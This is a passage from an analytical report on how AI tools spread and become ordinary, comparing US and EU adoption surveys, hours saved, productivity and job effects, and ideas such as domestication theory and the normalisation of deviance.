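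The next wave can't confirm this directly because the question and its answer options changed. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), which describes the October survey of 2,015 adults, notes that the highest answer is now "5 or more days" and that the question refers to the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week". However, these polls recruit people through a random sample of addresses, so they are less likely to over-represent keen internet users than a panel anyone can join.

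European surveys differ even more. The European Central Bank surveys about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro area countries. It found that the share of workers using AI on the job rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 41 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). Those who used AI did so about three days a week on average. But Digital Watch's *Workplace adoption of AI varies widely in the EU* puts workplace use in 2025 at 15 per cent, based on data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

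The figures differ mainly because they cover different populations. Eurostat's 15 per cent is a share of all people aged 16 to 74, including students, pensioners and others without jobs. If six in ten people of that age were working, 15 per cent of everybody would equal 25 per cent of workers. That closes more than a third of the gap with the central bank's 41 per cent. Some of the rest may come from differences in the countries covered and in the questions, since Eurostat asks only about generative AI tools.

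*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which analysed surveys of workers in Europe and the United States together, describes a gap in favour of the United States. Comparing the central bank's 52 per cent with the American 40.5 per cent would suggest the opposite. Rankings of countries are not very reliable unless they come from one survey that used the same question in every country.

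| Source | What counts as use | Population | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard University | Generative AI for any purpose | US adults aged 18 to 64 | August 2026 | 60.8% |
| Harvard University | Generative AI for the job | Employed US adults aged 18 to 64 | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Gallup | AI at work, a few times a year or more | US employees | August 2026 | 53% |
| Gallup | AI at work, a few times a week or more | US employees | August 2026 | 32% |
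| Ipsos | An AI service in the past week | US adults | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Cyprus Mail, on the European Central Bank | AI on the job | Workers in 11 euro area countries | 2026 | 52% |
| Watanabe, on Eurostat | Generative AI in the last three months | People aged 16 to 74 in the EU | 2025 | 32.7% |
| Digital Watch, on Eurostat | Generative AI for work | People aged 16 to 74 in the EU | 2025 | 15% |

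Surveys of firms give even lower figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, when about 41 per cent of workers were using generative AI. The figure for firms gives a bakery with four staff the same weight as a bank with forty thousand. Workers also use tools that their employers never adopted. In Gallup's survey for the second quarter of 2026, Kemp found that 47 per cent of employees said their organisation had integrated AI tools, while one in five were unsure whether it had.

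Companies that sell AI tools count active accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a figure of 700 million or more weekly users for early 2026, a number equal to about one in twelve people in the world. But one person may have several accounts, and the total can't show what share of nurses or pensioners uses AI, because it leaves out people who don't.

### Who took up the tools first

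The largest visible differences in AI use are between occupations. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the economists' paper of the same name, gives rates of use from 87.3 per cent for computer research scientists down to 5.3 per cent for animal caretakers. The rates for chief executives and financial advisers are near or above 80 per cent. In more than four-fifths of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI.

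Office clerks use AI tools less than researchers predicted from the tasks they do. Among medical secretaries and administrative assistants, 16.8 per cent use them, against a predicted 61 per cent. Among receptionists and information clerks, 7.6 per cent do. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and modest technical skills limit clerical workers' use. A housing clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot may therefore be using AI more than most people in similar jobs.

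Some people who use AI for their job may not admit it in surveys. Those who handle sensitive records, like the council staff in Eindhoven, have an obvious reason to deny it.

AI use is well above the predicted rate in other occupations, including special education teachers at 70.9 per cent and laundry and dry-cleaning workers at 49 per cent. The second figure is especially uncertain because the survey divides nearly 14,000 workers among a very large number of occupations, so some groups must be small. Occupation also leaves much of the variation in AI use unexplained, since users are a majority in only 40 per cent of occupations.

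Generative AI use also rises with education. In 2025, 49 per cent of highly educated people in the EU used it, compared with 25.7 per cent of those with a medium level of education and 22.3 per cent of those with a low level. Watanabe examined whether this gap was smaller than the education gap in internet use when a similar share of the population was online.

Hungary is an example of the method. In 2025, 29.6 per cent of Hungarians used generative AI, including 45.1 per cent of the highly educated group and 21.9 per cent of the low-education group, a gap of about 23 points. Internet use was closest to that overall level in 2004, at 27.7 per cent. That year, 68 per cent of the highly educated group and 12.5 per cent of the low-education group were online, a gap of more than 55 points.

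Across the 16 matched countries, the median gap was 28.6 percentage points for generative AI and 56.4 for the internet. The gap was smaller for AI in 15 countries. The ratio between the two groups' rates was also smaller for AI in 13 countries, all but Malta, Portugal and North Macedonia.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Far more Europeans have degrees now than in 2004, so the same overall rate can mean quite different rates within each education group. When Watanabe adjusted for the mix of education levels, the gap for AI was only about 10 or 11 points smaller than the internet's, and only seven or eight countries were left to compare. Without the countries matched to their first year of internet data, the result for ratios was also not statistically significant. The 16 countries mostly took up the internet late, so they don't represent the whole EU.

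Teenagers also complicate the comparison, because Europe's statisticians classify people by the education they have completed, so a 17-year-old who expects to go to university counts as low-education. This may be why the low-education group in Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used generative AI more than the population as a whole. But the gap in percentage points was still smaller for AI when Watanabe looked only at people aged 25 to 54 or 55 to 74, so students can't be the whole explanation.

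Young people are much more likely to use AI tools than the population as a whole. In the EU, 63.8 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI in 2025, nearly twice the rate for all people aged 16 to 74. In the United States, a 2025 YouGov survey cited by Brookings found that 76 per cent of adults under 30 used AI tools, compared with 56 per cent of all adults.

Countries that were late to the internet were not always late to AI. Among the countries that Watanabe matched, overall use of generative AI in 2025 ranged from 17.2 per cent in Turkey to 46.6 per cent in Estonia. Greece, where internet use did not reach 44 per cent until 2010, was at 44.1 per cent, well above the EU average. Workplace use follows the earlier pattern of internet adoption more closely. Digital Watch reports that northern and western Europe generally lead, with Norway at 35.4 per cent and Switzerland at 34.4.

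## How deeply AI tools are used, and what they have changed so far

In August 2026 about two in five American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it was used in only about 5 per cent of all working hours. Based on workers' own estimates, it saved about 2 per cent of total hours. Most executives see no effect yet on productivity or staffing at their firms. Economists have found little sign of job losses overall, though they disagree about the effect on early-career workers.

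### Deployment is not diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that access to AI tools should not be treated as adoption, or, as they put it, "deployment is not diffusion". Their main example is "thinking" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI added such models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day.

That figure describes the months before August 2025, and it seems to have applied only to people who didn't pay. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the share of users who used these models each day had risen from under 1 to 7 per cent on the free plan, and from 7 to 24 per cent on the paid Plus plan. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which chose between quick and thinking models automatically. The low figure does show that people can ignore a capability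 they already have, but much of the obstacle was having to pick the model from a menu, a step OpenAI removed in one update.

OpenAI later put the obstacle back for most people. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 the company stopped switching users of its free plan and its cheap Go plan to thinking models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* suggests that most users did not want to wait for an answer, which sometimes took several minutes. Free users' use of thinking models has probably fallen since, but OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, doesn't show whether it has, because it sorts messages by topic, region and age, and not by whether a thinking model answered.

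The closest measure of how deeply people used AI in 2026 is their use of agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), who all work for OpenAI as staff or paid contractors, analysed the use of Codex, an agent that OpenAI released in April 2025 for programming and that people now also use for other office work. Over four weeks ending in June 2026, fewer than 1 per cent of active users with personal accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3 per cent of those with accounts through an organisation and almost everyone at OpenAI. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had passed 10 million weekly users. That is less than 1.5 per cent of the 700 million or more people who used leading AI systems each week early in the year.

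User counts are a poor measure of how intensively those few people work with agents. Codex generated 16.5 per cent of the tokens (the small units of text that a model produces) that personal accounts received from Codex and ChatGPT combined. The share was 63.3 per cent for organisations and 99.8 per cent for OpenAI's staff. An agent can generate many tokens in one job, so these shares exaggerate how much work has moved to Codex.

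Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone determined adoption, people would use the same model in much the same way everywhere. The differences between the three groups therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor, who think organisations determine the pace of adoption. But OpenAI's employees moved nearly all their AI use to a new kind of tool within 14 months. They know the models well, face no limits on use and have managers who want them to use AI. Few housing offices are like that, but the example shows how fast an organisation can change when it faces few obstacles.

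Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than other services. They consider the comparison unfair because Instagram, Facebook and Twitter were of little use until other people had joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 to 200 million users. Their criticism of the comparison still holds, but the slowdown didn't last, given how many people use such systems now.

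### Doctors, lawyers and programmers

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who worked on AI 2027, had already replied to their original essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by AI Futures Project. He thinks they looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants software to predict sepsis holds long meetings, pays millions of dollars and trains its staff. But a doctor there can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether she has missed anything. Alexander says that he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly, mostly without involving their institutions.

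He cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. But in the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, one percentage point more than the year before. "Clinical decisions" may cover far more than diagnosis, but the gap is so wide that the 76 per cent probably reflects a very broad question or an unusually keen group of doctors. Bick and colleagues also found that American workers use AI for prescribing treatments much less than predicted from its capabilities. For the more serious medical uses, the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

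Alexander says the share of lawyers using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a single year. Overall use among American adults has grown by about 8 points a year, so part of that 60-point rise probably comes from a change in who answered or in what counted as AI. It is still believable that lawyers' use rose. Bick and colleagues found more AI use than predicted for several tasks, including researching laws and precedents, which supports Alexander's view that professionals with some freedom in their work don't wait for permission.

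His strongest example is programming. He cites a survey in which 62 per cent of programmers already used AI and another 14 per cent planned to. In the American survey for 2025 and 2026, about 80 per cent of computer programmers used it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, measured use from code instead of survey answers. They trained a program to tell human from AI-written code and ran it on contributions to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. By December 2024, AI was writing about 30 per cent of new Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) by American contributors.

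Yet they estimate that this much AI use raised the number of changes a programmer submitted by only 2.4 per cent. They call the estimate conservative, and it predates the agents that programmers use now. It supports Alexander's view that programmers adopted AI quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that their output rose little at first.

The best evidence that individuals adopt AI tools without their institutions comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024 in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including lawyers, software developers and office clerks. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40 per cent of workers had still used them at work, but only 7 per cent used them daily. Where employers did all three, 93 per cent had used them and 28 per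 cent did so daily.

Alexander is therefore right that many people start without approval, but regular use is much more common where the employer helps. Some of that difference may be because employers with enthusiastic staff buy the tools sooner.

Alexander also doubts that hours of use are a good measure of importance. He notes that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. He argues more broadly that a few key adopters matter more than the average one. He is right about hours when a single answer has large consequences. If the housing clerk spends two minutes asking a chatbot whether a tenant can legally be evicted and passes on a wrong answer, the harm doesn't depend on how long the exchange took. Hours are still the right measure for estimating how much more work gets done across an economy,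 because small savings matter there only if they happen often.

### Hours used and hours saved

Harvard University's tracker gives both quantities for August 2026. Workers used generative AI in 5.3 per cent of all working hours in the United States and saved time equal to 2.1 per cent of them. These percentages cover everyone with a job, including the majority who don't use AI at work. Dividing them by the 40.5 per cent who do gives an average for each user:

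- 5.3 / 40.5 ≈ 13 per cent of a user's hours involve AI, or a little over 5 hours in a 40-hour week.
- 2.1 / 40.5 ≈ 5 per cent of a user's hours are saved, or about 2 hours a week.

The calculation assumes that users and non-users work equally long weeks. If users work longer, the true percentages for users are slightly lower. The calculation also spreads the hours over some people who didn't use AI in the week in question, because the 40.5 per cent includes everyone who says they use AI for their job. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming count savings only for people who used AI in the previous week.

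In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 per cent of workers had used AI for work in the previous week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. AI use took up 6.3 per cent of all working hours and saved 2.2 per cent, or about 6.4 hours of use and 2.2 hours saved for each person who had used it that week. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports another American survey, in which the median user worked with AI for five hours a week, so the estimate of use seems at least roughly right.

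The time savings are harder to check because they rest on what people imagine. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), by the economists who run the survey, reports that respondents picture the previous week without generative AI and estimate how many additional hours they would have needed "to complete the same amount of work". Someone who now drafts letters with a chatbot may not remember well how long the letters used to take. The survey also can't distinguish a programmer who saved five hours from one who saved twenty, because the highest answer option is more than four hours.

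If the August figures are accurate, people did in 5.3 hours what would otherwise have taken 7.4, a gain of about 40 per cent while they were using AI. The St. Louis Fed economists estimated a gain of 33 per cent for late 2024, which they found to be in line with the average from several randomised experiments. The survey answers are therefore not wildly optimistic, though experiments tend to use tasks that suit the tools.

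Time saved rose from 1.4 per cent of all working hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor used a range of 0.5 to 3.5 per cent for the share of hours that involved AI in August 2024. That share is now well above the top of the range, even after the August dip. Use may continue to deepen, because people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. It still has much room to grow. Bick and colleagues asked workers which of their main tasks they use AI for, and found that fewer than 3 per cent of tasks were done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them.

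### Why saved time is not yet output

If the clerk saves two hours a week on letters, her office produces more only when she spends those hours on something useful. The St. Louis Fed economists point out that people whose employers don't know about the savings may work at an easier pace, which would make them better off without raising productivity. More encouragingly, 85 per cent of chatbot users in Denmark told Humlum and Vestergaard that they spent the saved time on other job tasks. Even then, the extra work may be worth less than the work it replaced, or may have to wait for somebody else's signature.

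The economists used a standard model of production to estimate how much the time savings could raise productivity. According to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, savings of 1.6 per cent of hours in early 2025 implied a 1.3 per cent gain in labour productivity since ChatGPT's release. At the same ratio, savings of 2.1 per cent would imply a gain of about 1.7 per cent. These are potential gains, which assume that people turn the time they save into output.

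Experiments on single tasks find much larger effects. SmartBrief describes three trials in which developers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, submitted about 26 per cent more sets of code changes a week, and a writing experiment in which people finished about 40 per cent sooner. Studies of whole jobs find smaller effects. Johnston and colleagues cite a field experiment in which workers given an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved time, especially on email, but the quantity and mix of their tasks changed little. A Gallup report by Kemp (2026), *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, has similar findings for November 2026. Frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort.

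Some of the benefit may also appear at home, where productivity statistics don't measure it. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied the web browsing of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from its users' existing habits, they predicted adoption from the sites each household had visited before ChatGPT existed. They estimate that adopters spent much more time on leisure sites and no less time on productive tasks such as job searches and study. They infer that ChatGPT made the productive tasks roughly twice as efficient. This inference depends heavily on their model, because they could not see how much people got done. Their estimate that leisure browsing more than quadrupled is also too large to take literally.

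### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, for an average of an hour and a half. But more than 90 per cent reported no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 per cent reported none on productivity, measured as sales per employee.

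These answers are consistent with the workers' estimates. If staff save 2 per cent of their hours and keep some of that time for themselves, the effect would be very hard to notice in a sales figure that also changes with prices and demand. Answers of "no effect" are therefore stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones.

The executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. About half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. Yotzov and colleagues call these effects "sizable" because productivity has grown slowly in many rich countries for years. They calculate that the employment cut would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028.

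The executives' forecasts are modest compared with some predictions in the public debate. Executives expect AI to raise productivity by less than half a percentage point a year, whereas Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Executives know their own firms well, but they have no special knowledge of what AI companies will release next. American employees, who disagree with executives, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

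### The productivity J-curve

Economists have a credible reason to expect disappointing productivity figures early on. In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips or stalls when a general-purpose technology is new and rises later. Firms first have to train people, redesign procedures and work out who checks what. Statisticians count the hours staff spend on this but not the skills and procedures they create, so the firm looks less productive than it is. Later the firm benefits from those skills and procedures without having to create them again, and its measured productivity rises.

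Suppose the housing office's hundred staff work 4,000 hours a week and settle 1,000 complaints, at four hours each. In the first year, chatbots save 80 hours a week, but training and rewriting the complaints procedure take 120. That leaves 40 fewer hours for complaints, so the office settles 990, a fall of 1 per cent. By the third year, the new procedure lets the tools save 240 hours a week, and training takes 40. The office then has 200 more hours for complaints than before the chatbots and settles 1,050, a rise of 5 per cent.

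Humlum and Vestergaard think Denmark was in the dip of such a curve in 2024. They found employers investing in training and oversight, and workers taking on new tasks such as checking AI output or drafting rules for using AI. About 17 per cent of chatbot users whose employers had AI initiatives reported new tasks, compared with 8 per cent of those whose employers had none.

An early drop in productivity is weak evidence for the J-curve, because a firm wasting money on a useless tool would also look unproductive at first. The explanation becomes more convincing if the firms that invested earliest begin to pull ahead of similar firms that didn't. By the end of 2024, the Danish workplaces that had invested most showed no sign of pulling ahead in employment or wage bills.

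### Jobs and first jobs

The same Danish study provides some of the strongest evidence on pay and jobs, because Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers to official monthly records. They compared how earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for people who adopted chatbots and for similar people who didn't. If earnings and hours would otherwise have changed equally in both groups, any difference in the changes is the effect of adoption. They found no difference, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent.

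This does not rule out small gains. If a worker saved 5 per cent of her hours and her employer passed on a third of the benefit, her pay would rise by less than 2 per cent. Adopters were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, often to better-paid work, though too few had done so to change average pay.

Hartley and colleagues examined whether job advertisements fell, or moves out of work rose, in US occupations more exposed to AI, meaning those where AI could help with more of the tasks. Their estimates pointed towards slightly fewer vacancies and slightly more job losses, but none of the estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. They could rule out anything close to large-scale displacement. Johnston and colleagues, however, cite a 2026 study of job advertisements that found lower demand for workers in jobs prone to automation and higher demand in jobs where people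 work alongside AI.

Researchers disagree most sharply about young workers. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of early-career Americans in exposed occupations had fallen steeply since 2022, and Hartley and colleagues cite two other studies that found losses among young or entry-level workers. Averages for the whole workforce could easily hide such a fall, since a firm can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off.

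Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in Denmark. But they also knew which workplaces had adopted chatbots, and early-career employment had changed no differently in those that encouraged their use than in the others. Chatbots therefore probably weren't directly replacing junior staff in Denmark by 2024. AI could still have contributed to the decline, because employers might hold back on hiring in anticipation of tools they haven't yet adopted, and the comparison would miss that. The finding also doesn't establish what happened in the United States.

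The Danish result is also about chatbots. The records end in December 2024, four months before OpenAI released its agent Codex. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. An agent that can complete a whole assignment is a closer substitute for a trainee than a chatbot that helps her draft a letter.

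## How AI tools come to seem ordinary

People can stop noticing an AI tool long before it changes how much their office produces. They often find it in software they already have and try it on something small. If that works, they go back to it, the people around them begin to expect it, and eventually they may stop calling it AI. The evidence for this sequence comes from separate surveys and usage records, not from a study that followed the same people throughout, so the order is partly inferred. The early steps have better support than the later ones.

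### Search boxes and small favours

Many people meet generative AI without looking for it. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a survey of about 12,000 people in six countries, 54 per cent had seen an AI-generated answer to a web search in the past week, while 34 per cent had used a tool such as ChatGPT. In France, where Google had not yet introduced its AI summaries, 29 per cent had seen such an answer, compared with 64 per cent in Britain. People who only wanted to search the web have hardly adopted AI when they see such an answer, but it makes AI text familiar to them.

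Age also matters less when a tool comes inside a familiar product. Young adults were much more likely than people over 55 to use ChatGPT, which users had to seek out. The gap was minimal for Microsoft's Copilot and for Meta AI, which Meta builds into WhatsApp and Instagram.

When people start typing their own requests, most of the requests are modest. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent. Practical guidance, which includes requests for a workout plan or hobby ideas, was the largest category at about 29 per cent, according to the United Nations University's summary. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or comment on the user's own text. This is a fairly safe way to begin,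 because people can usually tell whether a new version of their own text keeps their meaning. The same three topics led in the summer of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), even though agents could by then do much more.

However, the topic of a question doesn't show how much is at stake. Asking whether two medicines are safe together can take as few words as asking about a recipe, and software might well classify both questions as practical guidance.

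### From a trial to a habit

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50 per cent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The first figure is better evidence of habit, because the second is a running total that can only go up. OpenAI also left out people who sent no messages in the 28 days after opening an account, so the averages miss some people who never formed a habit.

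The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent in about a year. Chatterji and colleagues traced over two-thirds of the growth in these messages to people who were already using ChatGPT. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes later OpenAI data in which the share of work messages kept falling until December 2025. Part of that fall may have come from employees moving their work to company accounts, which these data exclude.

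### What colleagues and schools expect

People often get into the habit of using AI at work without their employer's knowledge. Human Resources Director reports that in a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, 76 per cent had used AI tools they found for themselves, and only 21 per cent had clear guidelines for their own role. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes an American survey in which 59 per cent of employees used AI tools that their company had not approved, as did 93 per cent of executives and senior managers.

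Written rules seem to have limited force here. Digital Today reports that in a survey by the software company PagerDuty, 86 per cent of office workers said their organisation had an AI policy. Yet two-thirds had used tools they thought the policy did not permit, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*, which covers the same survey. Companies that sell workplace software have a reason to publicise such numbers, and the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the surveys consistently show that unapproved use is common, and it is hard for a manager who uses unapproved tools herself to treat this as misconduct in others.

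When workers hide their use of AI, their colleagues can't copy it. HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reports that 57 per cent of workers surveyed across 47 countries had hidden their use of AI or been less than open about it. Expectations about output can still rise. If the housing clerk starts answering twelve letters in a morning instead of eight, her manager may come to regard twelve as normal without knowing how she does it, and a colleague who writes every letter herself will look slow. None of these surveys measured that effect, so this is only a plausible guess.

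Other expectations are stated openly. In *Resisting GenAI in Education* (2025), an American parent named Emily writes that her daughter's school district defended generative AI on school devices by saying pupils "need access to this transformative technology".

### How households tame a technology

Media scholars were studying this process decades before chatbots. In an essay published in 1992, Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley described how households "domesticate" a new technology, roughly as people tame an animal. Their account has four parts:

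- *Appropriation*: the household acquires the thing and makes it its own.
- *Objectification*: the household finds a place for it among its other possessions.
- *Incorporation*: people fit it into their daily routines.
- *Conversion*: they use it, or talk about it, in ways that tell outsiders something about themselves.

When a family bought a television, they put it in the living room and turned the chairs to face it. They ate dinner before the evening news and discussed the programmes at work the next day. Households also helped decide what a device was for. In the 1980s, many parents bought a home computer for schoolwork, but their children played games on it.

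A chatbot can follow a similar path. Suppose a father asks one to plan a dinner from what is left in the fridge. It works, so he does it every Sunday and tells a friend about it. His daughter starts using the same account for her essays, and the parents have to decide what counts as her own work. In Rogers's theory, there is one adoption, on the day the father first tried the chatbot. Domestication theory covers everything after that, including the parents' decision about the essays, and it allows for the family to stop using the chatbot and go back to cookery books.

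The theory fits chatbots less well than it fits television, which stood where everyone could see it and did much the same thing every year. A chatbot isn't a visible object in the home, so parents may not know that their child uses one. The company that runs it can also change it after a family has settled into a routine, as OpenAI did when it altered which model answers a question.

### When people stop saying "AI"

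The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example. Researchers had long treated it as a test of machine intelligence, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, many people concluded that it had merely calculated very fast.

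They had a point, because Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing except play chess. People who change their minds in this way may be raising the standard after a machine has met it, but they may also have learned that a task requires less intelligence than they had assumed.

In everyday life, AI tools seem ordinary mostly because people do not think of them as AI. *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* (Jones, 2025) reports a survey in which nearly all Americans used a product containing AI every week, but 64 per cent did not realise it. PhoneArena describes a similar Samsung survey of 2,000 adults. Half said they did not use AI on their phones, but when shown a list of AI features, 84 per cent of that half said they used them every day. The features people most often failed to recognise as AI included weather alerts and autocorrect.

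Such results depend heavily on what the pollster counts as AI. Samsung advertises AI features, and phones corrected spelling long before anyone marketed that as AI. Bender (2026), a linguist, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing label from its first use, in a 1950s grant proposal. If she is right, companies have stretched the term to cover autocorrect, and people who don't think of autocorrect as AI haven't forgotten anything.

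People still think of chatbots as AI. When Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked adults what technology first came to mind when AI was mentioned, 29 per cent named chatbots and 3 per cent search engines. Yet 61 per cent of the Americans in the Reuters Institute's survey had seen an AI search answer within a week. This suggests that a tool with its own name and website keeps the "AI" label longer than one built into something else, though it doesn't prove that people think of search as something other than AI, because they could name only one technology first.

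### Used to it, or ignoring it

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman argued that people adapt quickly to powerful AI. After some initial shock, he wrote, most of us are "pretty used to it". He gave the example of people who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anyone expects. He thought much larger changes would feel manageable for the same reason. As OpenAI's chief executive, Altman has an interest in people believing that, though his observation about the paragraph is easy to recognise.

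Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replied that most people are not used to AI and are "finding ways to mostly ignore it". They are busy, he argued, so they take a few easy gains and don't notice how much more the tools could do. Although he writes about AI for a living, he included himself, because he had not found time to work out everything OpenAI's latest models could do for him.

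The survey evidence on depth of use favours Mowshowitz, since there are very few work tasks where most of the people doing them use AI. But it can be sensible to ignore a capability. The housing clerk doesn't need a model that can prove theorems, and few people explore every function of a spreadsheet.

Altman describes how quickly surprise wears off, while Mowshowitz describes how little people know about the tools they have, and both can be right. The difference matters when someone cites the public's calm as a sign that society will cope with stronger AI. People would have some relevant practice if they had really adapted to the tools, but not if they had mostly ignored them. Mowshowitz adds that the world would not look strange just because someone was close to building superintelligence, so a calm period is weak evidence of what will happen once somebody builds it.

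### How uneventful use lowers the guard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals in the shuttles' booster rockets were supposed to contain hot gas. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the seals, which the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage, judged that the seal still had a margin of safety, and approved further flights. More damage followed, but each shuttle returned safely, and the engineers came to see erosion as an acceptable risk. On a cold morning in January 1986, the seals in one of Challenger's booster joints failed, and all seven people on board died.

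Vaughan's account is disturbing because hardly anyone in it was reckless. The engineers mostly followed the rules, but their idea of an acceptable result gradually changed, and every safe landing seemed to confirm it.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had spent much of the trip looking at her phone.

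Uber had relaxed its precautions in the months before the crash, cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the footage. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the programme, warned executives in an email that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. The investigators blamed the operator's inattention but also faulted Uber for doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The operator's lapse fits that description, while Uber's continued testing despite the damaged cars is closer to what Vaughan meant.

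Failures in office work are rarely so visible. Suppose a chatbot makes a serious mistake about tenants' rights in one letter out of 200. A clerk who carefully checks her first 50 letters has a 78 per cent chance (0.995 to the power of 50) of finding nothing wrong. She might reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, although 50 clean letters can't rule out even an error rate of 5 per cent. If she then sends 1,000 letters unchecked, about five tenants will receive seriously wrong advice, and she may never hear about it.

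Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including 32,000 workers. Desmarais (2025) reported that most employees admitted using AI results at work without checking the facts, even though only 46 per cent of respondents were willing to trust AI. So people can stop checking a tool's results without having decided that the tool is reliable. If Vaughan's idea applies here, these workers would have grown more careless with practice, but a single survey can't establish whether they did.

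There is some evidence that people are less careful with some AI answers than with others. The Reuters Institute found that 28 per cent of people who had seen AI search answers rarely or never clicked through to the sources, but many said they verified answers about health or politics elsewhere. That would be a reasonable way to divide one's attention, if people really do it and can tell which questions are risky. The clerk's letters are risky partly because they look routine.

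### The argument over the word "normal"

In her November 2026 talk, Watters objected to calling AI a "normal" technology, arguing that the word implies that science and technology move inevitably towards progress. People who accept that view have little reason to ask who chose the direction. She drew on the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* describes how corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America. In her view, promoters of computing have long told people to surrender to the inevitable, whether doom or abundance, and she insists that people have a choice. She acknowledged that her reading of Narayanan and Kapoor might be ungenerous, and that they had adopted the word to resist claims about superintelligence.

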